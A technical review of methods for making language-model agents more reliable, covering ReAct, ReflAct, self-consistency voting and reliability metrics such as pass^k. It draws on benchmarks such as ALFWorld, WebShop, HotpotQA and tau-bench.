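# Self-Consistency, Self-Refinement, ReAct and Planning in LLM Agents: Where They Help and Where They Fail

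## Interactive decision tasks and how reliability is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses the next action. Its environment is everything outside the model that it acts on or gets information from, including websites, software tools, games, users and the scorer that decides whether the task went well. An observation is what the environment returns after an action. A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. Companies use such agents to handle refunds, repair software and buy things, but an agent that gets a job right on one run may well get it wrong on the next.

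Researchers have proposed several methods to make agents more reliable. In ReAct, the model writes a short thought, acts, and reads the resulting observation before writing the next thought. Self-consistency means sampling several answers, actions or whole runs and taking the most common one. In Self-Refine, the same model drafts, criticises and rewrites its own output. In Reflexion, the agent writes down why a run failed and uses the note in the next run. Planning means setting out or simulating several future actions before choosing the next one. Whether any of these methods helps depends largely on the kind of mistake the agent was making.

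### The agent loop

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) models an interactive task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a set of observations, an instruction and a reward. The agent sees only the observations, which reveal parts of the state.

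Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, spell this out for business tasks such as changing a hotel booking. The hidden state holds the company's database, what a simulated customer knows and wants, a log of events, and whether the run is still going. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, which is a customer's message or the result of a tool call. It then picks an action a_t: a reply, another tool call, or stopping. Its choice can depend only on the history so far,

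h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t).

When a task ends, a set of pass-or-fail checks inspects the final database, any side effects and, on some tasks, the agent's last message. The score is the product of the check results, so an agent scores zero if it fails any check, for example by refunding the right order but also changing another customer's account.

Interactive tasks are much more complex than answering a single question, where the model sees the whole question at the start and its answer doesn't change the environment. In an interactive task, the agent's actions change the state, and some changes (a purchase, a sent email, a deleted file) are hard or impossible to undo. Early mistakes also affect what the agent sees later. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step two may spend the rest of the run reading accurate information about the wrong person.

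Long runs make this worse. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair broken software services, and the average run took 68 steps. If all 68 steps had to be right, and each went right 99% of the time, only about half of the runs would succeed. Real tasks are more forgiving, since an agent can often notice a bad step and correct it.

For a fair comparison, each repeated run must also start from the same state. Li and colleagues reset the database and open a fresh tool session for every attempt, because a refund issued in one run would otherwise still be in the database for the next. A live shop or database often cannot be reset, so a scheme that needs several complete runs of the same task cannot be carried over directly.

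### The test environments

Much of the research on these schemes uses the same few environments. One is ALFWorld, a text game about household chores (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). It has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and reserves 134 games in unfamiliar rooms for testing. The agent types commands and reads a description of its current location and the result of its last action, so it has to open drawers and cabinets to find things. A failed command returns only "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent that always takes its top choice then tends to repeat the failed command.

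WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, collected 12,087 written shopping requests for it. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size, and clicks "Buy", which ends the run. The reward is

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1),

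where "price met" is 1 or 0 and r_type is a factor that falls when the agent buys the wrong sort of product. The product attributes that count towards the reward are not on display as a list; the agent must infer them from titles and descriptions. Suppose a request names two attributes, one colour and a price limit. Buying the right shoe in the wrong colour earns 3/4.

The task score is 100 times the average reward, while the success rate is the percentage of runs with a reward of exactly 1. The best system in 2022 had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%, compared with 82.1 and 59.6% for human experts. Mistaking the task score for the success rate would make the 2022 system seem about twice as reliable as it was.

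HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. It becomes an agent task when the model has to look up those facts. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents separate tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and submit the answer. Each question came with ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant. An agent can do little damage in this task because searching changes only what it has read.

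*SmartPlay* (2023) is a collection of games including rock paper scissors, the survival game Crafter, navigation in Minecraft and the two-armed bandit. In the bandit game, the agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. A good choice can still lose, so one result is weak evidence of whether the agent chose well.

Tau-bench (2024) simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company policy and changes bookings or orders in a database. Some of its early answer keys were flawed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 version from Sierra, the company that created the test, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

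### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs that fully succeed. Two other measures describe repeated runs. If one run of a given task succeeds with probability p, then over k independent runs

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one run succeeds;

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

A task's success probability p is unknown, so researchers run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. A benchmark reports the average of these estimates over its tasks.

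Pass@k is the natural measure when there is a way to pick out a successful run, such as a test suite for code. Pass^k suits customer service, where every customer gets one run and expects it to work. The two measures can differ widely. At a 90% success rate per run, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while at least one success in eight is practically certain.

Tau-bench made the gap between single-run and repeated-run success well known. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 60% of single runs on the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight runs on only about 25% of tasks. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that frontier models in 2026 routinely exceed 80% on one run in the older domains. On a harder banking domain, which requires searching 698 documents, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% on one run and 20.6% on four. Other new benchmarks show drops too. *BizAgentBench* (2026)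 reports that GPT-6 Sol fell from 61.3% to 40.0% over three runs, and Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times.

| Benchmark and model | One run | All k runs | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 60% | 25% (k = 8) | 1.7% |
| Tau-bench banking, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2.0% |
| BizAgentBench, GPT-6 Sol (2026) | 61.3% | 40.0% (k = 3) | 23.0% |
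| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 66.5% | 47.5% (k = 20) | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 (2026) | 57.4% | 17.6% (k = 20) | below 0.01% |

The last column is the one-run success rate raised to the power k, and every measured figure is far above it. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, points out that the power rule assumes independence and that real runs often deviate from it. Differences in task difficulty alone can cause this, even if the runs don't influence one another. An agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 60%, whereas an agent with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 1.7%. GPT-4o was between these two cases.

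So the 43% figure is right for a single task with p = 0.9, but too low for a whole benchmark with an average of 90%. The table also suggests that the models fail in different ways. Claude Opus 5 is nine points ahead of Kimi-K3 on one run but thirty points ahead on twenty. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.35% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once in twenty runs but only 10.93% every time, and most of its failures were on tasks it solved in other runs.

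### What an average leaves out

An agent's success rate doesn't measure how predictable or how serious its failures are. Of two agents that succeed 90% of the time, one might always fail on the same tenth of tasks, which its owner can learn to hand to a person, while the other fails at random. Two agents could also have the same success rate if one made formatting errors and the other deleted files. Rabanser and colleagues therefore draw on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to split reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

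| Dimension | Metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate over repeated runs |
| | Action types | 1 minus the average divergence between two runs' mix of actions |
| | Action order | 1 minus the average edit distance between two runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
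| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and field names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher confidence than a failure |
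| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

The outcome metric is 0 when an agent succeeds at a task half the time and 0.64 when it succeeds 90% of the time, but it is 1 when the agent always fails. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to separate reliability from ability, so a high score alone does not show that an agent performs well. They also leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

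One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on tau-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files. Each task ran five times, with sampling randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many had trouble when an instruction was reworded.

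The study used one agent design per benchmark, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than several in the table of repeated runs above. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the study's list of dimensions, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

### Three kinds of error

A different division, by where a mistake comes from, is more useful for judging the schemes. For example, a customer might want waterproof sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars.

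A sampling error is a mistake that an agent makes in some runs of a task but not others. For example, in two runs out of ten, an agent might forget to select the colour before clicking "Buy" and order white shoes by mistake, but complete the other eight runs correctly.

A systematic error is one that most runs of the same model share. For example, suppose a model is asked to buy a waterproof shoe and finds one that the product page correctly describes as water-resistant. The model takes that to mean waterproof and buys the shoe in nearly every run.

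An environment-rooted error is caused by missing, false or misleading information in the agent's environment. For example, if a product page wrongly lists a shoe as waterproof, an agent shopping for waterproof shoes can read the page carefully, reason correctly and still buy the wrong one.

Some faults in the environment are transient, such as a search that times out, and may disappear when the agent retries. Others persist, such as stale data, which is on Gupta's list of faults. For example, a shop's server may keep returning an old price however many times the agent queries it.

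Repeated runs expose sampling errors because the outcomes differ. But they don't distinguish a model's systematic errors from persistent errors caused by the environment, since both repeatedly produce the same wrong purchase. Telling them apart requires correcting the page and rerunning the same model.

Mehta tested four models on 200 HotpotQA questions, with ten runs per question. Depending on the model, the agent was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, meaning that it took at most two different action sequences in ten runs and its most common answer was incorrect. Such cases made up 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four models, but only 25% of the errors by Llama 3.1 70B.

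On the hardest questions, an annotator found that about 30% of the answers scored as consistently wrong were correct but had failed the scorer's text matching. For example, one agent answered "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

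## ReAct: reasoning between actions

ReAct changes the agent loop in one way: between actions, the agent can write a note that has no effect on the environment. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, call the note a thought and treat it as an extra kind of action. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent picks each step from the larger set

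Â = A ∪ L.

A thought from L is added to the history but, unlike an action from A, returns no observation. If c_t is everything the agent has read and done so far, then after a thought â_t the agent chooses its next step based on c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t).

The original method needed no training. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with one to six worked examples of similar tasks. A person had written the thoughts in these examples, and the model continued in the same format.

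### One run in ALFWorld

The worked example for the ReAct agents in *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) is a run in which the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I must find a spray bottle, take it and put it on the toilet. It is probably in a cabinet, on the countertop or near a sink. I'll start with cabinet 1. | Go to cabinet 1 | A cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
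| (none) | Go to cabinet 2 | The cabinet is closed |
| (none) | Open cabinet 2 | A candle and a spray bottle |
| I have found the spray bottle. Next I need to take it. | Take the spray bottle | You pick it up |
| I have the spray bottle. Next I need to put it on the toilet. | Go to the toilet | A soap bottle is on the toilet |
| (none) | Put the spray bottle on the toilet | Done |

In the first thought, the agent splits the task into stages and uses general knowledge about bathrooms to decide where to look. In later thoughts, it notes that a stage is finished and names the next, which should stop it from losing track of which stage it is on. Its actions move it around and change the room. It learns facts about this particular room only from the observations. The model could guess that spray bottles are kept in cabinets, but it had to open cabinet 2 to find one.

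Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action in their question-answering examples. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where runs can be long, they let the model decide when to think, and half of the steps have no thought.

A thought matters only if it changes the next action. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld's 134 test games and computed the entropy of its choices, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible actions. The average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. When the researchers replaced the model's thought with wrong ones in one game about heating an apple, the probability shifted towards wrong actions, so a thought makes the agent more decided whether or not it is right.

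### The original results

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of the thoughts by deleting them from the worked examples, and called the result Act. They tried six sets of examples on ALFWorld. The best ReAct set succeeded in 71% of the games and the best Act set in 45%. People usually quote the 71%, but ReAct averaged 57% over the six sets, and its worst set reached 48%. The choice of examples changed ReAct's success rate by up to 23 points, nearly as much as the 26-point gap between the best ReAct and Act sets.

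The gain also depended on the type of task. With each method's best set, ReAct was 22 points ahead on heating an object but only 4 points ahead on moving one, and the two methods tied at 41% on moving two objects.

The content of the thoughts mattered too. In one variant, the thoughts were limited to restatements of the current goal and subgoal, with no reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. That variant's best set reached 53%.

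On 500 WebShop requests, ReAct raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. The task score, which gives credit for partly correct purchases, rose less, from 62.3 to 66.6. Yao and colleagues found that the thoughts helped the agent connect a request such as "space-saving" to the sizes on a product page.

Thoughts helped less on question answering. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, a set of questions, and FEVER, a set of claims to verify. Their agent could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a word on it and submit an answer. They mainly compared it with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning and answers from memory. They also tried self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chain-of-thought samples, in this case 21.

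| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Voting over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Voting, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then voting if there is no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored higher than Act but lower than plain chain-of-thought, partly because an unhelpful search result could make a run fail. Voting scored six points higher than ReAct, though it used 21 samples.

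The last two rows combine ReAct with voting. One method starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer has less than half of the samples, on the theory that a split vote means the model doesn't know the answer. The other starts with ReAct and switches to voting if the agent hasn't answered within seven steps (five on FEVER). Both beat voting alone on both datasets, and with only three to five samples they matched the score that voting alone reached with 21.

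These switching rules detect only disagreement and delay, so the hybrids help when a model's samples disagree or an agent gets stuck, but they miss errors that cause neither. If PaLM gives the same wrong fact in most samples, the first hybrid never searches. The second hybrid never votes if a ReAct agent reads a misleading page and answers promptly.

### Which part of the prompt does the work?

ReAct's prompt combines thoughts, their position between actions, and worked examples that closely resemble the task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) varied these one at a time on ALFWorld. A later version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop and the Act baseline. Both versions changed only the examples, not the games.

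To test whether the placement of thoughts mattered, the researchers moved all the thoughts in an example to its beginning. To test whether their content mattered, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They also reversed the order of the sentences within each thought and inserted failed actions into the example.

To test whether similarity between the examples and the task mattered, they replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", while the game kept the original names. They also tried taking one or both examples from another of ALFWorld's six task types. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the other two models played 60.

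| Worked examples (success rate, %) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act (no thoughts) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions inserted | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
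| One example of another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that models using ReAct were retrieving and adapting the example in the prompt rather than reasoning about the task. They rule out interleaving thoughts with actions as the source of ReAct's success, because moving the thoughts away from the actions improved every OpenAI model's results. They also rule out the content of the thoughts, because removing it often did little harm. But when both examples came from another task type, every model's results fell to single digits, even though up to 80% of the actions are the same across types.

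Two further findings support the same conclusion. The success rate of GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object but the game required placing two. After writing a thought, the model chose an invalid action 40% of the time.

### Brittle examples or useless reasoning?

The results are good evidence that ReAct prompts with worked examples are brittle, but much weaker evidence that reasoning doesn't help an agent.

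Moving the thoughts to the start changes only the position of the reasoning. This version scored higher than Act for three of the four models in the table, by 12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18 for GPT-3.5 Instruct. The placebo is a fairer test of content. With it, Claude 3 Opus lost almost 27 points, while GPT-4 gained 10.

Sixty games are also too few to establish small differences. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. (Bhambri and colleagues report about 10 points, which would be correct for 100 games.) But GPT-4 won 42 of 60 games with Act and 16 with ReAct. That gap is far too large to be chance, so adding thoughts lowered the success rate for that model and prompt.

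The collapse in the last row could also have happened because the model didn't know the right command, even if it reasoned correctly about the task. The model learns the game's commands from the examples. For heating tasks, Verma and colleagues substituted examples of putting an object somewhere, like the spray bottle run above, which contains no command for heating.

Performance also depends on the examples when all the thoughts come at the start. In that setup, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type. Bhambri and colleagues report results for Act, which has no thoughts, only with matching examples, so their results don't show whether it would have done any better with mismatched ones.

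At least one failure was due to output format. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in every condition because it put explanations before its commands, and they deliberately kept the same parser for every model. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, GPT-4o won 85.1% of the games with ReAct.

The WebShop results are harder to interpret. No model succeeded on more than 8% of requests under any prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in 2022. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen requests no longer resembled the worked example. This is probably not the full explanation, because the original study used a single example for 500 different requests. With success rates this low, and only 50 requests each for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, one prompt also could not do much worse than another.

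*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long stretch of reasoning before they reply. Its test suite, LaRMA, includes 55 tasks each from ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. GPT-4o completed 82% of the WebShop tasks with ReAct, compared with 2% in Bhambri and colleagues' test, so the two set-ups must differ greatly.

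When Zhou and colleagues removed all the worked examples from the ALFWorld prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 89% to 5% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 84% to 11%. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 84% to 64%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on fell from 89% to 71%. On HotpotQA, where the commands are simpler, no model's score changed by more than six points.

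This supports one of the critics' central points, that much of the older models' success on ALFWorld came from the examples. But the reasoning models kept most of their success without any examples to copy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they succeed by retrieving from the prompt.

### ReflAct: stating where things stand

Kim and colleagues accept that ReAct's thoughts often mislead the agent, but they attribute this to the kind of thought ReAct produces, which usually names the next action. In one of their games, the agent had to find a bar of soap, clean it and put it on the countertop. It picked up a soap bottle from cabinet 1, put it back, and then decided to search cabinet 1 again, although it had already seen that there was no bar of soap inside. It got stuck in a loop and failed the task.

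In ReflAct, the agent must describe its state in relation to the goal before acting. Where the ReAct agent in the spray bottle run notes that it should take the bottle, a ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle and is closer to placing it on the toilet. This description doesn't specify the next action, but it forces the model to recall where it is and what it is holding.

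Kim and colleagues compared ReflAct with ReAct and with an agent that writes no thoughts. They tested all three on ALFWorld, 211 simulated science tasks from ScienceWorld, and 20 text adventures from the Jericho collection. Each cell gives the success rates for no thoughts, ReAct and ReflAct, in that order.

| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | Jericho (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 / 85.1 / 93.3 | 50.2 / 55.9 / 57.8 | 10 / 20 / 35 |
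| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 / 53.0 / 66.4 | 21.8 / 37.0 / 37.0 | 5 / 15 / 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 / 81.3 / 83.6 | 46.4 / 53.1 / 58.8 | 5 / 10 / 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 / 29.1 / 60.5 | 14.2 / 27.5 / 33.2 | 0 / 0 / 10 |

ReflAct was never worse than ReAct. But its headline gain of 36.4% on ALFWorld is an average of relative improvements, and most of it comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate doubled. The gain was 31 percentage points for that model, 13 for GPT-4o mini, 8 for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On Jericho, ReflAct's 15-point lead with GPT-4o amounts to three games.

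ReAct beat the agent without thoughts in every comparison except Llama 3.1 8B on Jericho, where neither won a game. Bhambri and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4. Although ReAct did better on average, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B failed some ALFWorld games with ReAct that they won without thoughts. ReflAct was never the only method to fail a game.

The example in the ReflAct prompt has a description before every action, whereas the one in the ReAct prompt has a thought before only half of them. This complicates the comparison, because the agents may have differed in how often they wrote as well as in what they wrote. A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that content matters apart from frequency. An agent that stated only the current state and the goal had about the same success rate on ALFWorld as ReAct. One that stated both and then reasoned about the next action reached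 39.6%, 21 points below ReflAct.

ReflAct's description of the state is only as accurate as the observations it is based on. In one run, the agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at the countertop, and the game returned "Nothing happens". The agent wrote down where it was, inferred that it had to be at the fridge, went there and finished the task. It could recover because its recorded position was correct and common sense was enough to work out why the action had failed, which the game's message didn't explain.

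### What remains of ReAct

The 2022 study hinted that prompting would not be the best way to get this behaviour. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting was the worst of the four methods compared on HotpotQA. After Yao and colleagues trained those models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best method, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any prompting method.

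Developers have since trained reasoning and tool use into models, so a model no longer needs an example to show it to think first. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes how a reasoning model in a ReAct loop produces reasoning text at every step before calling tools, then reads the results.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether written thoughts still add anything by running two ordinary models and two reasoning models with and without the ReAct thought. Reasoning models keep using their built-in reasoning when the ReAct thought is removed from the prompt, so for them the test measures what the thought adds to that reasoning.

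| Model (accuracy with / without thoughts, %) | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 / 76.4 | 70.9 / 78.2 | 27.3 / 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 / 83.6 | 70.9 / 87.3 | 30.9 / 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.6 / 80.0 | 78.2 / 70.9 | 43.6 / 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89.1 / 94.6 | 76.4 / 89.1 | 30.9 / 43.6 |

Each cell covers 55 tasks, so one task is worth 1.8 points, and several of these differences are only two or three tasks. The larger differences suggest that thoughts helped the ordinary models on ALFWorld, where an agent has to keep track of places and objects, but not on WebShop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without the extra thoughts on all three sets, by seven tasks on each of WebShop and HotpotQA, while DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without them on all three.

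Zhou and colleagues found a new problem with reasoning models, which sometimes wrote out several future actions with imagined observations instead of acting and waiting for the real result. On a test of calling tools with the right parameters, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16%, compared with 89% for GPT-4o, apparently because DeepSeek-R1 made up data when no real result was available. ReAct's alternation between acting and reading the result guards against this if the program running the agent enforces it.

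The ReAct prompt that *DeReAct* (2026) uses as a baseline reflects the change. The baseline is run on GAIA's research tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. The prompt describes the loop in a few instructions. The model must give exactly one thought and one action per reply and may not plan several steps ahead.

A separate reasoning step can still help in some designs. In March 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only lets the model write a thought between other tool calls. On tau-bench's airline tasks, the tool and a prompt with examples of good reasoning raised the single-run success rate from 37% to 57%. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised it from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic later advised developers to use the model's built-in reasoning instead in most cases, because that feature had improved.

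A scratchpad can still be useful, though. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, a 2026 study of agents that solve visual puzzles, found that removing a similar tool lowered pass@2 from 57.5% to 51.75% and cost by 32%.

A newer design question is whether an agent should keep its reasoning from earlier steps. MiniMax (2025) found that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau², a successor to tau-bench, when developers passed its earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and 64 when they didn't. The difference on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, 69.4 against 67.2.

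In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) got a different result with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step, they deleted the reasoning blocks that a second model predicted best, about 80% of the total, and kept every action and observation. The average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read a quarter fewer tokens.

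The two findings may be compatible. Wang and colleagues found that old reasoning matters mainly while it contains the only record of a conclusion. When a conclusion was only in the thoughts, the agent later had to reason or plan afresh in 67% of cases, compared with 36% once the conclusion was in a file, a tool result or another outside record. Software repair leaves such a record in the code, but when an agent talks to a customer, its conclusions may exist only in its reasoning. That would explain why MiniMax saw a large loss on Tau² and a small one on SWE-bench Verified, although neither team tested this directly.

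## Self-consistency: voting over actions and over whole runs

ReAct changes what an agent writes during a run, whereas self-consistency samples the model several times on the same input and takes the most common result. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for questions that a model answers in one reply. It is harder to use with agents because they could vote at many points and because two good actions or runs often look different.

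### Voting on single answers

The original method has three steps. The prompt first shows the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. The model then produces m outputs with random sampling switched on, so each output i has its own reasoning r_i and its own final answer a_i. The last step ignores the reasoning and picks the answer with the most votes,

a* = the answer a that maximises Σ_i 1(a_i = a),

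where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if output i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise.

Self-consistency with 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was smaller on commonsense questions (79.0% to 80.7% on one set) and for a weaker model, UL2, which went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that the method works because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. If so, a vote can succeed even when the model is usually wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and ten different wrong answers 7% of the time each. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about three. But if the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will probably win,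 and more samples make this more likely. With unlimited samples, voting gets a question right exactly when the correct answer is the model's most common one.

Wang, Wei and colleagues note that self-consistency applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, unless someone can define when two open-ended answers agree. They also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that output, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as the plain vote, because these probabilities were similar across outputs. Choosing the answer with the highest average probability, however few votes it had, scored only 22.1%.

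Newer models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answer HotpotQA questions up to 20 times, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points, or one question in 250. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on the maths set MATH-500. Loo considers this a poor gain for 15 times the computation, although it removed four fifths of the few remaining errors. Another model chose the most consistent answer in this study, so the method was not a strict count of votes.

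A vote can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested votes over five samples on maths problems, using two very small models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The paper calculates that a perfect rule for when to vote would reach 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always voting. No such rule exists in practice, since applying it would require knowing the answers, but the gap means that voting often discarded a correct single answer.

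### Actions or whole runs

One way to use self-consistency in an agent is to vote on each action. At step t, the model proposes k actions based on the same history h_t, and the program running the agent carries out the most common one. The program carries out only one action per step, so this works even in a live shop. But h_t includes any mistakes the agent has already made, so every proposal starts from them.

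Votes on actions, unlike votes on maths answers, can also be split between several good options. Suppose an agent looking for a spray bottle proposes opening each of three equally sensible cabinets 20% of the time, and repeating a useless command the other 40%. The useless command wins the vote even though 60% of the agent's proposals are good.

The other way is to complete the whole task k times and vote on the results. The runs are separate, so a bad early step in one run spoils only one vote. Because ten complete runs in a live shop would place ten orders, this method needs an environment that the developer can reset (such as ALFWorld or a test copy of a database) or one that the agent only reads (such as the HotpotQA paragraphs).

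Some tasks allow a compromise in which the agent does everything before the irreversible step several times, votes, and then takes that step once. For example, browsing WebShop doesn't change the shop, so an agent can search for a product ten times and buy only the one that wins the vote.

### When voters share mistakes

The usual case for voting comes from a simple calculation. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

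10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

With 21 such voters, the majority is right 97% of the time. If there are only two possible answers and each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

Voters who tend to be wrong on the same tasks are worth less. If r is the average correlation between two voters' being right, then n voters are worth about

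n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives this by matching how much the share of correct votes varies. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten. The value never exceeds 1/r, however many voters there are. Because the formula describes how much the vote share varies, it doesn't directly give the majority's error rate.

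Let S stand for everything the voters have in common and p(S) for each voter's accuracy given S. Aksu also proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half, provided p(S) is never exactly one half. So if shared causes can make the typical voter wrong more often than right, some error will remain however many voters are added.

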